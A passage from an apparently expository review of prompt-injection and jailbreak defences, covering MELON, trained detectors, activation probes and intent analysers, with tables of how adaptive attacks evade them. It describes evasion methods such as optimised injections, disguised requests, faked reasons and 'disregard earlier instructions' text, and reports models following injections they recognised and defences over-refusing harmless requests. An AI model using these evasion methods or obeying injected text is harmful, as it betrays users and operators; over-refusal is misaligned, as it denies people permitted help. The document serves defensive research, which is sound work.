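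MELON is for assistants that use tools, such as a program that sends email. It runs the assistant twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise whatever the tools returned in the first run. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check tomorrow's appointments, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email the guest list to a stranger. If the assistant tries to send the same email in the second run, when it has been asked only for a summary, the instruction must have come from the calendar, and MELON raises an alarm.

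Nasr and colleagues defeated both DataSentinel and MELON. Against DataSentinel, they used reinforcement learning to find injections that left the dummy task undisturbed but made the target model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's. The target did so with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. Against MELON on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search that used no information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time. When the search was given full details of MELON, it found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

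Both defences observe the model in a substitute situation and assume that an injection will have the same effect there as in the real one. This is a weakness because an attacker who finds any difference between the two situations can write an injection that works in only one of them. Hiding the details of the substitute makes such a difference harder to find, but the 76% result shows that an attacker may find one by chance.

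### Trained detectors against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran their adaptive tests on four trained detectors: ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor, a commercial service from Google. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office tasks with simulated tools. An automated search generated injections and used the detector's score and decision on each to improve them over as many as 800 attempts. The first three columns of the table are for an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

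| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of static attack | Success of adaptive attack | Success of adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard would have looked perfect in the static test. It was also the most resistant to the adaptive attack, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Prompt Guard left the assistant almost as useful as before and stopped almost nothing. The attacks did not take long to find either. The median number of attempts before the first success was 13 with no detector and 46 with PIGuard. (The figure of 81% for ProtectAI's detector is not directly comparable with the 75% for no defence, because Nasr and colleagues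 left out some attacks that this detector blocked by mistaking the target information for an attack.)

Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues explain that many of the successful injections read like routine workplace instructions or a step the task required. They were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention to override the user's request. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many real workplace documents, and false-positive rates were already high.

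This explanation relies on harm and intention, which a purely structural detector should not need to consider. Each of these injections was still an instruction in a place that should have contained only data. But a real office document might contain the same sentence for good reason, and only the user's request, which the trained detectors did not have, would show whether the assistant should act on it.

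In Nasr and colleagues' competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, people collectively did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. For one task per defence, Nasr and colleagues also compared the share of submissions that succeeded with and without the defence on six versions of commercial models. The share was lower with MELON on five of the six, in one case falling from 11.1% to 0.4%, but higher with Prompt Guard on five of the six. A detector should not make attacks easier, so the rise probably reflects differences in who took part and how hard they tried, which could have affected the MELON figures too. Still, the results suggest that a behavioural test such as MELON may slow people down even though a determined attacker can beat it.

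### A later detector tested by its author

Some developers now test their own detectors this way. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that adapts a method biologists use to find similar stretches in two genetic sequences. It lines up incoming text with known attacks and gives partial credit for synonyms, so that a reworded attack still matches. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks in their original form, but none after an attacker who knew its synonym table revised them.

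A second detector in the same project looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document, which might mark the start of planted text. Its F1 was 1 on an artificial test that Munirathinam created for the project, but 0 on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. An adaptive attack reduced its detection rate from 100% to 0%.

The project's full set of detectors caught all 20 inputs that had evaded the style detector. Munirathinam takes this as partial support for combining detectors that work in different ways. But the attacker had designed those inputs to evade only the style detector, so they were a static test of the others. Nasr and colleagues evaded combinations of detectors by using a search that responded to the whole system.

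### The case for keeping detectors

Nasr and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping detectors as part of a larger defence. A detector is easy to add, requires no change to the main model and can block attackers who lack the skill or patience to adapt. PIGuard, for example, reduced the success rate of a well-known static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero.

How much a detector helps depends on the model it protects. The same static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector. Chen and colleagues collected injections from real websites and tried them on seven assistants. Unchanged, the injections achieved the attacker's goal in only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After an automated program revised them in response to each assistant's behaviour, they succeeded in 31% to 95%. Newer models may already resist most of the crude attacks that detectors can catch, and detectors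 tend to miss the adapted attacks that still work on these models. Detectors are therefore most useful for older or weaker models. An operator who needs protection from a capable attacker has to rely on something else, such as a design that limits what injected text can make the assistant do.

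## Signals inside the model

A prompt injection can avoid stock phrases, harmful wording and odd formatting, but it can't succeed without changing what the model does. Some researchers therefore look for attacks in the model's computation instead of in the text. They hypothesise that hostile inputs alter that computation in a recognisable way, whatever their wording. The approach also has theoretical appeal, because one proof about the limits of prompt filters doesn't apply to filters with access to a model's internals.

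### Activations, probes and attention

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's activations, a list of often several thousand numbers, using information from earlier tokens. The activations of a prompt's last token are especially informative because the model uses them to choose the first word of its answer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

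score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability of attack = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the examples labelled as attacks score high and the others score low. A probe this simple can succeed only if the model already represents the difference in a form that a weighted sum can detect. The probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

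A model uses attention to draw on other tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If a head places 0.7 of its weight on the user's request and 0.3 on an email, it is drawing mostly on the request.

### A probe on the final token

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, built a detector that checks whether untrusted data contains an instruction. (The lead author is not the Zou who led the work on GCG.) PIShield works in three steps:

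1. It gives the data, such as an email, to a language model without the user's request.
2. It records the final token's activations at one chosen layer.
3. It applies a linear probe and flags the data if the probability of an injection exceeds 0.5.

To train the probe, Zou and colleagues collected 10,000 clean passages and made 10,000 more with instructions inserted. They trained a separate probe for each layer and kept the one most accurate on examples held back from training. The activations can come from a different model than the one under attack, so the operator of a closed model can run a small open-weight model beside it.

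On average, PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injections. In the same tests, ProtectAI's text classifier missed 76% of injections. But PIShield does not receive the user's request, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag legitimate instructions.

### Where the model directs its attention

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) proposed a detector that needs no training on collections of injections. They had noticed that some attention heads move their weight from the user's instruction to the attacker's during an injection, a shift they call the distraction effect.

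The first task is to find the heads that show it. Attention Tracker processes 30 ordinary sentences, with and without a simple injection, and measures how much weight each head places on the user's instruction when the model is about to answer. It keeps a head if

(μ_clean − 4σ_clean) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

where μ is the average weight and σ its standard deviation. Suppose a head's average is 0.60 on clean sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The result is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, so the head qualifies. If the clean standard deviation were 0.06, the result would be negative and the head would not qualify.

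For each input, the detector averages the weight that the chosen heads place on the user's instruction and flags the input if the average is too low. In Llama 3 8B, only 0.3% of heads qualified. Using only those heads gave an AUROC of 0.99 on one collection, compared with 0.82 using all heads. Across five small models and two collections, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00.

A detector can have a high AUROC on every collection of texts and still need a different threshold for each. When Zou and colleagues tested Attention Tracker, it flagged 98% to 99% of clean texts in two collections of long documents, yet missed 53% to 100% of injections in four collections of short ones. A long document may draw attention away from the request merely because it contains more tokens. Hung and colleagues had found that attention to the instruction fell as length increased, but considered the effect negligible.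 *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the method to more realistic assistants and proposes replacing the threshold with a trained classifier, which would make the method less simple.

### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Sarthak Gupta and Priyanka Tembey compared five internal detectors on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They gave each model 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts, each with a trusted task followed by external content. Language-model judges found that Qwen followed 800 of the injections and Gemma followed 569.

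The comparison included three methods besides PIShield and Attention Tracker. One was an exposure probe from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trained to recognise when an assistant's latest tool result contains an injection. Role Confusion measures how closely the external text resembles a system message in the model's activations. J-lens translates activations into words the model may be about to use, and the detector looks for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud".

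The table shows the AUROC for attacks that worked and attacks that failed, each compared with the same harmless prompts.

| Detector | Qwen, worked | Qwen, failed | Gemma, worked | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
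| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, while the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong sign that something is wrong, which may also help the model reject the injection. A subtler injection may produce a weaker sign but have more influence on the answer. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring that influence because it checks which text the model draws on as it begins to answer.

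An injection that the model ignores does no direct harm, so a detector that mostly catches failed attacks protects less than a reader would expect from its overall score. It can still warn an operator that someone is attacking. On Gemma, PIShield had an AUROC of 0.935 for all attacks and Attention Tracker had 0.707, but Attention Tracker did better on the attacks that worked.

The successful and unsuccessful attacks were different texts, however, so differences in length, wording or type of attack may explain part of the gap. The original PIShield also reads only the untrusted data, but in this comparison it read the whole prompt, which always contained the user's instruction. Gupta and Tembey retrained the probe for this format with 680 pairs of prompts, compared with 20,000 examples for the original. The original design may therefore perform better than this version's score of 0.637.

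Gupta and Tembey also cite more direct evidence from BASIS, a study by Qin and colleagues. A probe trained to detect the presence of an injection did so perfectly, but it separated successful injections from unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained to detect success reached 0.953. Presence and success therefore seem to produce different signals inside the model, and a developer has to choose which to detect.

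### Stable signatures or familiar datasets

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) conclude from a study of jailbreaks that "adversarial intent leaves stable latent-space signatures". They recorded activations and attention outputs at each layer of eight models. They then reduced each prompt to 20 numbers with a tensor decomposition, which finds common patterns in a multidimensional table, and trained a small classifier on those numbers. The classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, even in early layers.

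Kadali and Papalexakis describe early layers as representing local patterns of syntax, so the classifier may have detected vocabulary or format there rather than intent. Most of the jailbreaks used conspicuous devices, such as assigning the model a persona or telling it to drop its rules. None came from an optimisation program such as GCG.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the signal to block jailbreaks. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, they skipped the layers that most strongly indicated a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent answers as successful blocks, and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. The test and training jailbreaks came from the same public collection, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources.

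*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much worse a probe performs on prompts from unfamiliar sources. Fomin trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 18 collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and harmless texts. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, but 0.912 when the test collection was left out of training. The probe flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. Probes on three other models had similar or larger drops in AUROC.

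Many of the collections contained only hostile or only harmless prompts, so a probe could often classify a prompt correctly by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source from the same activations 89% of the time. Removing the information that best identified the source slightly lowered the probe's accuracy on unfamiliar collections, which suggests that the signs of an attack and the signs of its source overlap. The probe still detected more injections in external data than Prompt Guard 2 did at matched false-positive rates, so not all of its success came from recognising sources.

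Probes can also respond to length, position or appearance. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang examined a probe for assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The probe separated visible injections from clean material with an AUROC of 0.998. Against a scrambled control, its AUROC fell to 0.489, about the same as guessing.

Dong and colleagues took more care to test their exposure probe on new material. They trained a probe for each of eight models, which ranged from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and tested it on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were not in its training data. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98, but two of the four "unseen" attack templates reused most of the wording of a training template. The probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on material from two other benchmarks, which is better evidence that it generalises. Gupta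 and Tembey trained versions of the probe for the two models they studied and applied them to a different prompt format. The overall AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma.

### Intent, structure or training labels

A probe on a model's activations can distinguish harmful from harmless uses of a dual-use request only if the text contains signs of the sender's purpose. If two people send the same question in the same context, the model computes the same activations for both, so the probe gives them the same score.

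The training labels determine which signs are useful to a probe. For PIShield and the exposure probe, the labels record a structural fact, whether researchers inserted an instruction into the data. The label "jailbreak" usually depends on someone's judgement of what a prompt is meant to achieve. Fomin's "malicious" label also covers plainly worded harmful requests, so a probe trained on it can learn to recognise harmful content.

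A probe trained on a structural label does not necessarily learn structure. To find out what their probes had learned, Dong and colleagues asked each model to choose between opposing statements about its situation, then looked for the statements whose answers best tracked both the probe's score and the presence of an injection. The best match differed between models. For Qwen3-8B, it was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond, which is a structural feature. For GPT-oss-20B, it was that a tool result seemed to contain malicious instructions, which refers to purpose. For Gemma-4-31B, it was that injected instructions might be influencing the planned response, which is an effect. The general statement that there was a risk of prompt injection was not the best match for any of the eight models. These correlations do not prove what the probes use, but they suggest that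 probes trained on the same kind of label can rely on different signals.

Experiments on base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, also leave the question open. Zou and colleagues found no layer of the base Llama-3.1-8B that worked well for PIShield, and inferred that the signal depends on training a model to follow instructions. Dong and colleagues found strong signals in two base models from the Qwen family, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. The Qwen models may have learned more about instructions during pretraining than Llama did, or the exposure probe may respond to something simpler, such as the wording of the attack templates.

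### Recognising an injection without resisting it

Chen and colleagues found that browsing assistants can recognise an injection and still fail to resist it. Dong and colleagues looked for the same failure in the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B. They selected 634 turns in which the latest tool result contained an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. They then used another language model to judge the reasoning and the action that followed.

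| Reasoning and action | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the risk but did not respond safely | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not mention the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

The first group includes turns in which the model did the attacker's task or prepared to do it. These figures come from a small model in settings chosen to be difficult, so other assistants may behave very differently.

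Whenever the probe's score passed 0.5, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning against carrying out tasks found in tool results. On the hardest tests, this reduced the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the warning on every turn gave a similar rate of 3.6%, but the model completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% when the warning depended on the probe's score.

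The probe made less difference on a more capable model. With Qwen3.5-27B, attaching a plain safety reminder to every tool result reduced attack success from 34.6% to 0.1%, and the assistant completed 89.0% of ordinary tasks. With the probe and the inserted passage, attack success was 0% and the assistant completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks.

### Attackers who target the detector

Of these detectors, only PIShield faced an attacker who optimised against the detector itself.

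| Detector | Attacks used in testing | Optimised against the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Fixed injections and a white-box search by its designers | Yes |
| Attention Tracker | Fixed injections, and some that Gupta and Tembey strengthened against the model | No |
| Exposure probe | Fixed injections, and others rewritten until they worked on the model | No |
| Fomin's probe | Fixed collections of prompts | No |
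| Kadali and Papalexakis's classifier | Fixed jailbreaks | No |

The exposure probe detected the rewritten injections almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on two models. But the program that rewrote them selected for success against the model and was not given the probe's score. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not show that the probe would withstand an attacker who targets it.

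In the attack on PIShield, Zou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and the probe. They used GCG to search for injections that minimised

−log(1 − p) + λ × (loss on the attacker's desired answer)

where p is the probe's probability of an injection and λ sets the balance between the two goals. After 100 steps of the search on 100 examples from each of four collections, PIShield still missed no more than 2% of the injections. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two goals may conflict, because whatever makes the model follow a text also makes the text register as an instruction. If so, PIShield detects a trace that the attack needs.

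The experiment is too limited to establish this. It used one search program with one value of λ, and Jain and colleagues had already found that GCG performs poorly when given a second goal. Zou and colleagues report how often PIShield missed the optimised injections, but not how often those injections worked on the model. Their result could therefore reflect the difficulty of searching over text rather than a real conflict between evading the probe and influencing the model. The probe's score varies smoothly with the activations, much as an image detector's score varies with the pixels, so a better search program might find injections that do both.

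## Defences that infer what the user wants

An attacker can often evade a structural detector by changing how an attack looks without changing its aim. Most intent-based defences therefore use a language model to describe what the sender wants, and the system then answers or refuses based on that description.

### The case for judging purpose

A jailbreak can take many forms. For example, a pupil who wants the answer sheet from a tutoring assistant can disguise the request as one for a play, a poem, a translation of a teacher's notes or a list of "wrong" answers to avoid. A detector trained on plays may miss the poem, and the pupil can invent a new disguise in a minute. The pupil's aim is always the same, so a defence that can recognise an attempt to get the answers does not need examples of every disguise.

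Judging purpose could also help detect harmful requests in plain English, which have no unusual structure for a structural detector to flag, and wording that is harmless in one context but used in an attack in another.

Researchers use "intention" to mean either the underlying request, such as getting the answers to a homework assignment, or the sender's reason for making it, which might be to cheat or to check a younger brother's work. A model can often work out the underlying request from the text, but the text may contain no sign of the reason.

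### Stating the intention before answering

The simplest method requires no training. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) prompt a chatbot twice. They first ask it to state the essential intention of the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, without answering. They then tell it to answer with that intention in mind while following its safety rules. They reasoned that an elaborate disguise distracts a model from the harmful question inside it, and that having the model state the question counteracts this.

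The tests covered eight models and four or five sets of jailbreaks, including role-play, nested stories and prompts from automatic search programs. Intention analysis cut the average success rate from 79% to 2.9% on Vicuna-7B, from 70% to 8.3% on MPT-30B-Chat and from 60% to 3.7% on DeepSeek-67B-Chat. When Vicuna-7B instead had to judge whether each prompt was harmful, 49% of the jailbreaks still succeeded. With a plain safety reminder, the rate was 48% on Vicuna-7B but 5.4% on DeepSeek-67B-Chat, nearly as low as with intention analysis.

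Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with the stated intentions replaced by a meaningless placeholder or random tokens. Even when every intention was wrong, fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks in one large collection succeeded, far below the rate without a defence. Correct intentions gave better protection, but much of the benefit evidently did not depend on them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the format of the exchange, and the safety instructions in both prompts may also have contributed.

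Identifying the intention did not guarantee a safe answer either. Several models identified it almost every time, but their rates of harmful answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B-Chat.

Intention analysis had a modest effect on most models' ordinary answers. The largest drop was for Llama3-8B, whose answers beat reference answers 69.6% of the time with the method and 78.8% without it. These tests did not focus on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a cautious model is most likely to refuse. *AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the method to models that accept images as well as text.

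### Training a model to state the intention

Intention analysis depends on how well a model can recognise a disguised request without being trained to do so. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, by Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), introduces Intent-FT, a method that trains the model for this task. They took 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with a plain version. A larger model was given both versions and wrote an explanation of how the disguised one led to the plain one, followed by a safe answer. The training data also included several hundred ordinary instructions with explanations of their intentions.

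The explanations do not label requests as harmful or harmless, because a wrong label could make the model refuse an innocent user. After training, a marker added to each request prompts the model to state the intention before it answers.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful requests. One attack, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite each request in response to the target's answers. A second attack adds a suffix to a handwritten template and keeps changing the suffix. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 10.

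| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Suffix search | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Suffix search | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Suffix search | 63% | 48% | 0% |

Intention analysis did much worse here than in its original tests, probably in part because both attacks revised their prompts in response to the defended model. They also adapted to Intent-FT, which did better than intention analysis in every case but still let through nearly half of one set of attacks. Neither attack was designed specifically to make the model misstate the user's intention.

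Yeo and colleagues also tried 250 harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam. Intention analysis made the models more likely to refuse these questions. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to its repeated safety reminders. Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini less likely to refuse them than they were with no defence.

Yeo and colleagues found better evidence that the content of the stated intention matters. When they gave untrained models the intentions written by trained ones, many PAIR prompts that had worked stopped working. The effect was nearly complete on GPT-4.1 mini but small on Qwen. But a stated intention that spells out a harmful aim may simply act as a warning.

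The main comparison also does not isolate the effect of stating intentions. The model given ordinary safety training saw no disguised requests, so training on them may explain part of Intent-FT's advantage.

### A separate analyser

An operator can also have another model judge requests and block harmful ones before they reach the chatbot. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built such an analyser from GPT-4.1 mini. It reads the whole conversation, because a harmful aim may emerge gradually. Its prompt includes warnings that senders may fake a benign intent and that harmless requests can contain wording typical of jailbreaks. The analyser votes several times, and if neither verdict leads by at least two votes, it judges the request again using the competing explanations.

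Zhao and colleagues used two automated attacks on a GPT-4.1 mini chatbot. DAGR searches for a single message that works, while X-Teaming plans a conversation of several turns. The table shows the average success rates across four collections of harmful requests.

| Defence | DAGR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 91% |
| Safety reminder | 33% | 80% |
| Intent analyser | 55% | 66% |

The analyser did better than the reminder against attacks spread over a conversation, where reading the full history should help. The reminder did better against single messages, although it is only a few sentences added to the prompt. With the analyser in place, between 48% and 78% of the attacks in each collection still succeeded. The main results do not include how often the analyser alone blocked harmless requests.

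An attacker who can keep trying needs the analyser to make only one mistake, and each refusal helps the attack program improve its next attempt. Zhao and colleagues built the analyser as a comparison for their main defence, ProAct, which replaces refusals with harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak, so the attack program stops searching. With ProAct added to the analyser, attack success fell to between 6% and 40%. This is likely to work less well on a person, who may notice that the answer is useless and try again.

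### Matching the request with the answer

An attacker can fill a prompt with misleading text, but a successful jailbreak still has to produce an answer the attacker wants. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, use this constraint in a defence called SENTINEL. It compares the prompt with the beginning of the model's answer to find the parts of the prompt the model is responding to.

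SENTINEL divides the prompt and the answer into overlapping passages of 5, 10 and 15 tokens and represents each passage by its average activations. It then gives every passage a weight, with the weights in the prompt adding up to 1 and those in the answer doing the same. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ pᵢ qⱼ D(i, j) − α × (Σ pᵢ pₖ D(i, k) + Σ qⱼ qₗ D(j, l))

Here p and q are the weights in the prompt and the answer, and D is the squared distance between two passages. The first sum is small when the selected parts of the prompt and answer have similar meanings. The other sums favour variety, which makes the selection less likely to shrink to a single passage, and α sets the balance between them and the first sum.

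Suppose the pupil's prompt has one passage about a teacher in a purple hat and another asking for the homework answers, and the model has begun to list the answers. The hat passage is 1.6 from the model's answer, the homework passage is 0.4 from it, and the two passages are 1.5 apart. With α at 0.25, putting all the weight on the homework passage gives a total of 0.4. Dividing the weight equally gives 1.0 − 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.81. The first total is lower, so SENTINEL would select the homework passage and give the hat passage little weight.

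SENTINEL then discards tokens with low weights and scores the harmfulness of the remaining text using the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. It checks after every ten tokens of the answer, up to ten times, and stops the answer if the score is too high.

Chen and colleagues tested four small models on seven attacks, with 300 cases for each. No attack succeeded more than about 7% of the time with SENTINEL in place. The table shows the changes for two of the attacks and two types of harmless request.

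| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Ordinary requests refused | Borderline but safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44% → 6% | 26% → 2% | 1% → 3% | 16% → 34% |
| Llama3-8B | 45% → 1% | 18% → 2% | 1% → 3% | 7% → 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% → 4% | 67% → 2% | 1% → 2% | 2% → 25% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% → 6% | 67% → 7% | 1% → 2% | 5% → 21% |

SENTINEL blocked between a fifth and a third of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Chen and colleagues describe its rate of mistaken refusals as low, and several competing defences refused more. SENTINEL recovers the underlying request rather than the sender's reason for making it, then judges how harmful that request appears. This judgement is closer to content-based detection than to an assessment of purpose, which may explain the refusals.

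Chen and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to Vicuna-7B and SENTINEL's matching step. The attacker optimised a suffix to make the request's important words score lower than the irrelevant ones. When the attacker required only a compliant opening, the matching step usually ranked the words wrongly, but the answers often drifted off topic and only 3% to 7% of the attacks worked. When the attacker also required the answer to begin by naming the harmful task, the matching step ranked the words almost perfectly, and 4% to 5% of the attacks worked.

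This supports the idea that the answer has to reveal the request. However, the attacker did not try to lower the harmfulness score, although they could also calculate and optimise it. Requiring the opening words to name the task also made matching easier than it would be if the attacker could get the same information in less direct language.

### Structural patterns as evidence of intent

A defence can also infer intent from structure. Fang and Fang (2026), in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, suppose that the harmful parts of a prompt are connected to one another in a different way from the rest. Their detector turns the prompt into a graph, with tokens or phrases as points and the similarity in meaning between each pair as the strength of the link. It then calculates

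L = D − A

where A is the table of link strengths and D holds the total strength of each point's links. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, written λ₂, is low when the graph nearly separates into two groups.

For example, if four words form two pairs, with links of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between words from different pairs, λ₂ is 0.4. If every link were 0.9, λ₂ would be 3.6. A low value might indicate a harmful request inside an unrelated story, but it could equally come from an email pasted below a question about tax.

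The detector combines λ₂ with other graph measurements and a compressed summary of the prompt's meaning, and a small classifier learns which combinations indicate an attack. Across three collections, Fang and Fang report an average detection accuracy of 92.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Without the graph measurements, accuracy fell to 85.3% and the false-positive rate rose to 5.5%. On a new collection with role-play, code and multilingual attacks, accuracy was 89.7%.

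The graph therefore seems to add useful information, but perhaps not about intent. The training data included toxic prompts as well as jailbreaks, so the classifier may partly be detecting harmful content. Fang and Fang did not test an attacker who rewrote prompts to change the graph. Their results on a collection called JailBreakBench are also not comparable with those of Yeo and colleagues, because the collection contains 5,000 prompts and the benchmark of that name that Yeo and colleagues used has 100 harmful requests.

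### Misleading the analyser

A model that analyses intentions has to read text written by the attacker, and that text can contain instructions to the model. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a jailbreak included an instruction to disregard earlier instructions. Under the intention-analysis prompt, the model was only supposed to state the intention. It identified the harmful request correctly, but then fulfilled it in the same reply. It refused at the second step, after it had written the harmful text.

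An operator could hide the analysis from the user, which would have prevented harm in that example. But the same style of jailbreak can also make the final answer harmful. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on two newer models, two kinds of long, elaborate jailbreak succeeded 9% to 13% of the time against two-step intention analysis, and less than 1% of the time against SENTINEL. SENTINEL's advantage was smaller against PAIR, and intention analysis did slightly better against GCG. Attacks designed to manipulate the apparent intent can succeed far more often. *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they succeeded 87% to 97% of the time on GPT-4o with defences based on intention analysis.

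Several defences make a simple instruction to the analyser less likely to work. Intent-FT trains the model on disguised requests, a separate analyser keeps its verdict out of the chatbot's conversation, and SENTINEL does not ask a model for a written verdict. The attacker can still influence the result of each defence, because it is calculated from the attacker's words.

### Faked and missing reasons

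An attacker may be able to mislead the analyser by supplying a respectable reason for the request, without giving the analyser any instructions. They usually do not have to prove that the reason is true. Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026), in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, note that a system cannot reliably evaluate intent when a user conceals it, and OpenAI has moved from judging intent towards judging outputs.

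An analyser can give stated reasons little weight, as Zhao and colleagues' instructions encourage. But most people who claim to be nurses or teachers in such requests may be telling the truth, and they would lose the benefit of explaining themselves. A better response is to check whether the reason fits the details requested. A nurse treating an overdose needs to know about symptoms and antidotes, but has no obvious need to know how to hide the drug's taste. This check works against careless lies, but a careful attacker can ask only for details that fit the story.

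Users often don't give a reason that the analyser can examine. Suppose 1,000 people send the same one-line question about the lethal dose of a common medicine, and two of them plan to poison someone. An analyser that sees only this line has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it will either obstruct 998 innocent people or help two poisoners.

Supporters of intent-based detection can reply that no defence reading only that line would do better, and that many real requests contain more evidence. A system can also ask a follow-up question, look at the rest of the conversation or consider how much harm an answer could do. Some purposes become visible only across many requests. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that intent is one uncertain piece of evidence among several rather than a fact that a detector can read from a prompt.

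### One task with three purposes

A test of whether models adjust to the user's purpose has to change the purpose while keeping the task the same. Otherwise the harmful requests may also be longer, more technical or about different subjects. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 115 sets of requests. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts. One language model wrote the prompts, another checked them, and four people reviewed the results.

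The benchmark tests how ordinary chatbots answer these requests, not how well a separate detector classifies them. A grading model decides whether each answer is safe (1) or unsafe (0) and rates its helpfulness between 0 and 1. The main score is

utility = safety × helpfulness

so an unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is. Another measure, triplet safety, is the share of sets in which the model answers all three versions safely. A model that answers each version safely 80% of the time could have a triplet safety anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on whether its failures fall on the same tasks.

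Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety. Average utility ranged from 0.23 to 0.56, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest. A perfect utility score is unrealistic because a model can give only limited safe help with a malicious request. On the dual-use versions alone, average utility was 0.48.

The paraphrases provide the most direct evidence of whether wording affects a model's response. They keep the meaning and ambiguity of the dual-use request, so a model that responds to purpose should treat them alike.

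| Answers to the five versions of a dual-use request | Share of sets |
|---|---|
| All safe | 53.2% |
| All unsafe | 21.4% |
| Some safe, some unsafe | 25.4% |

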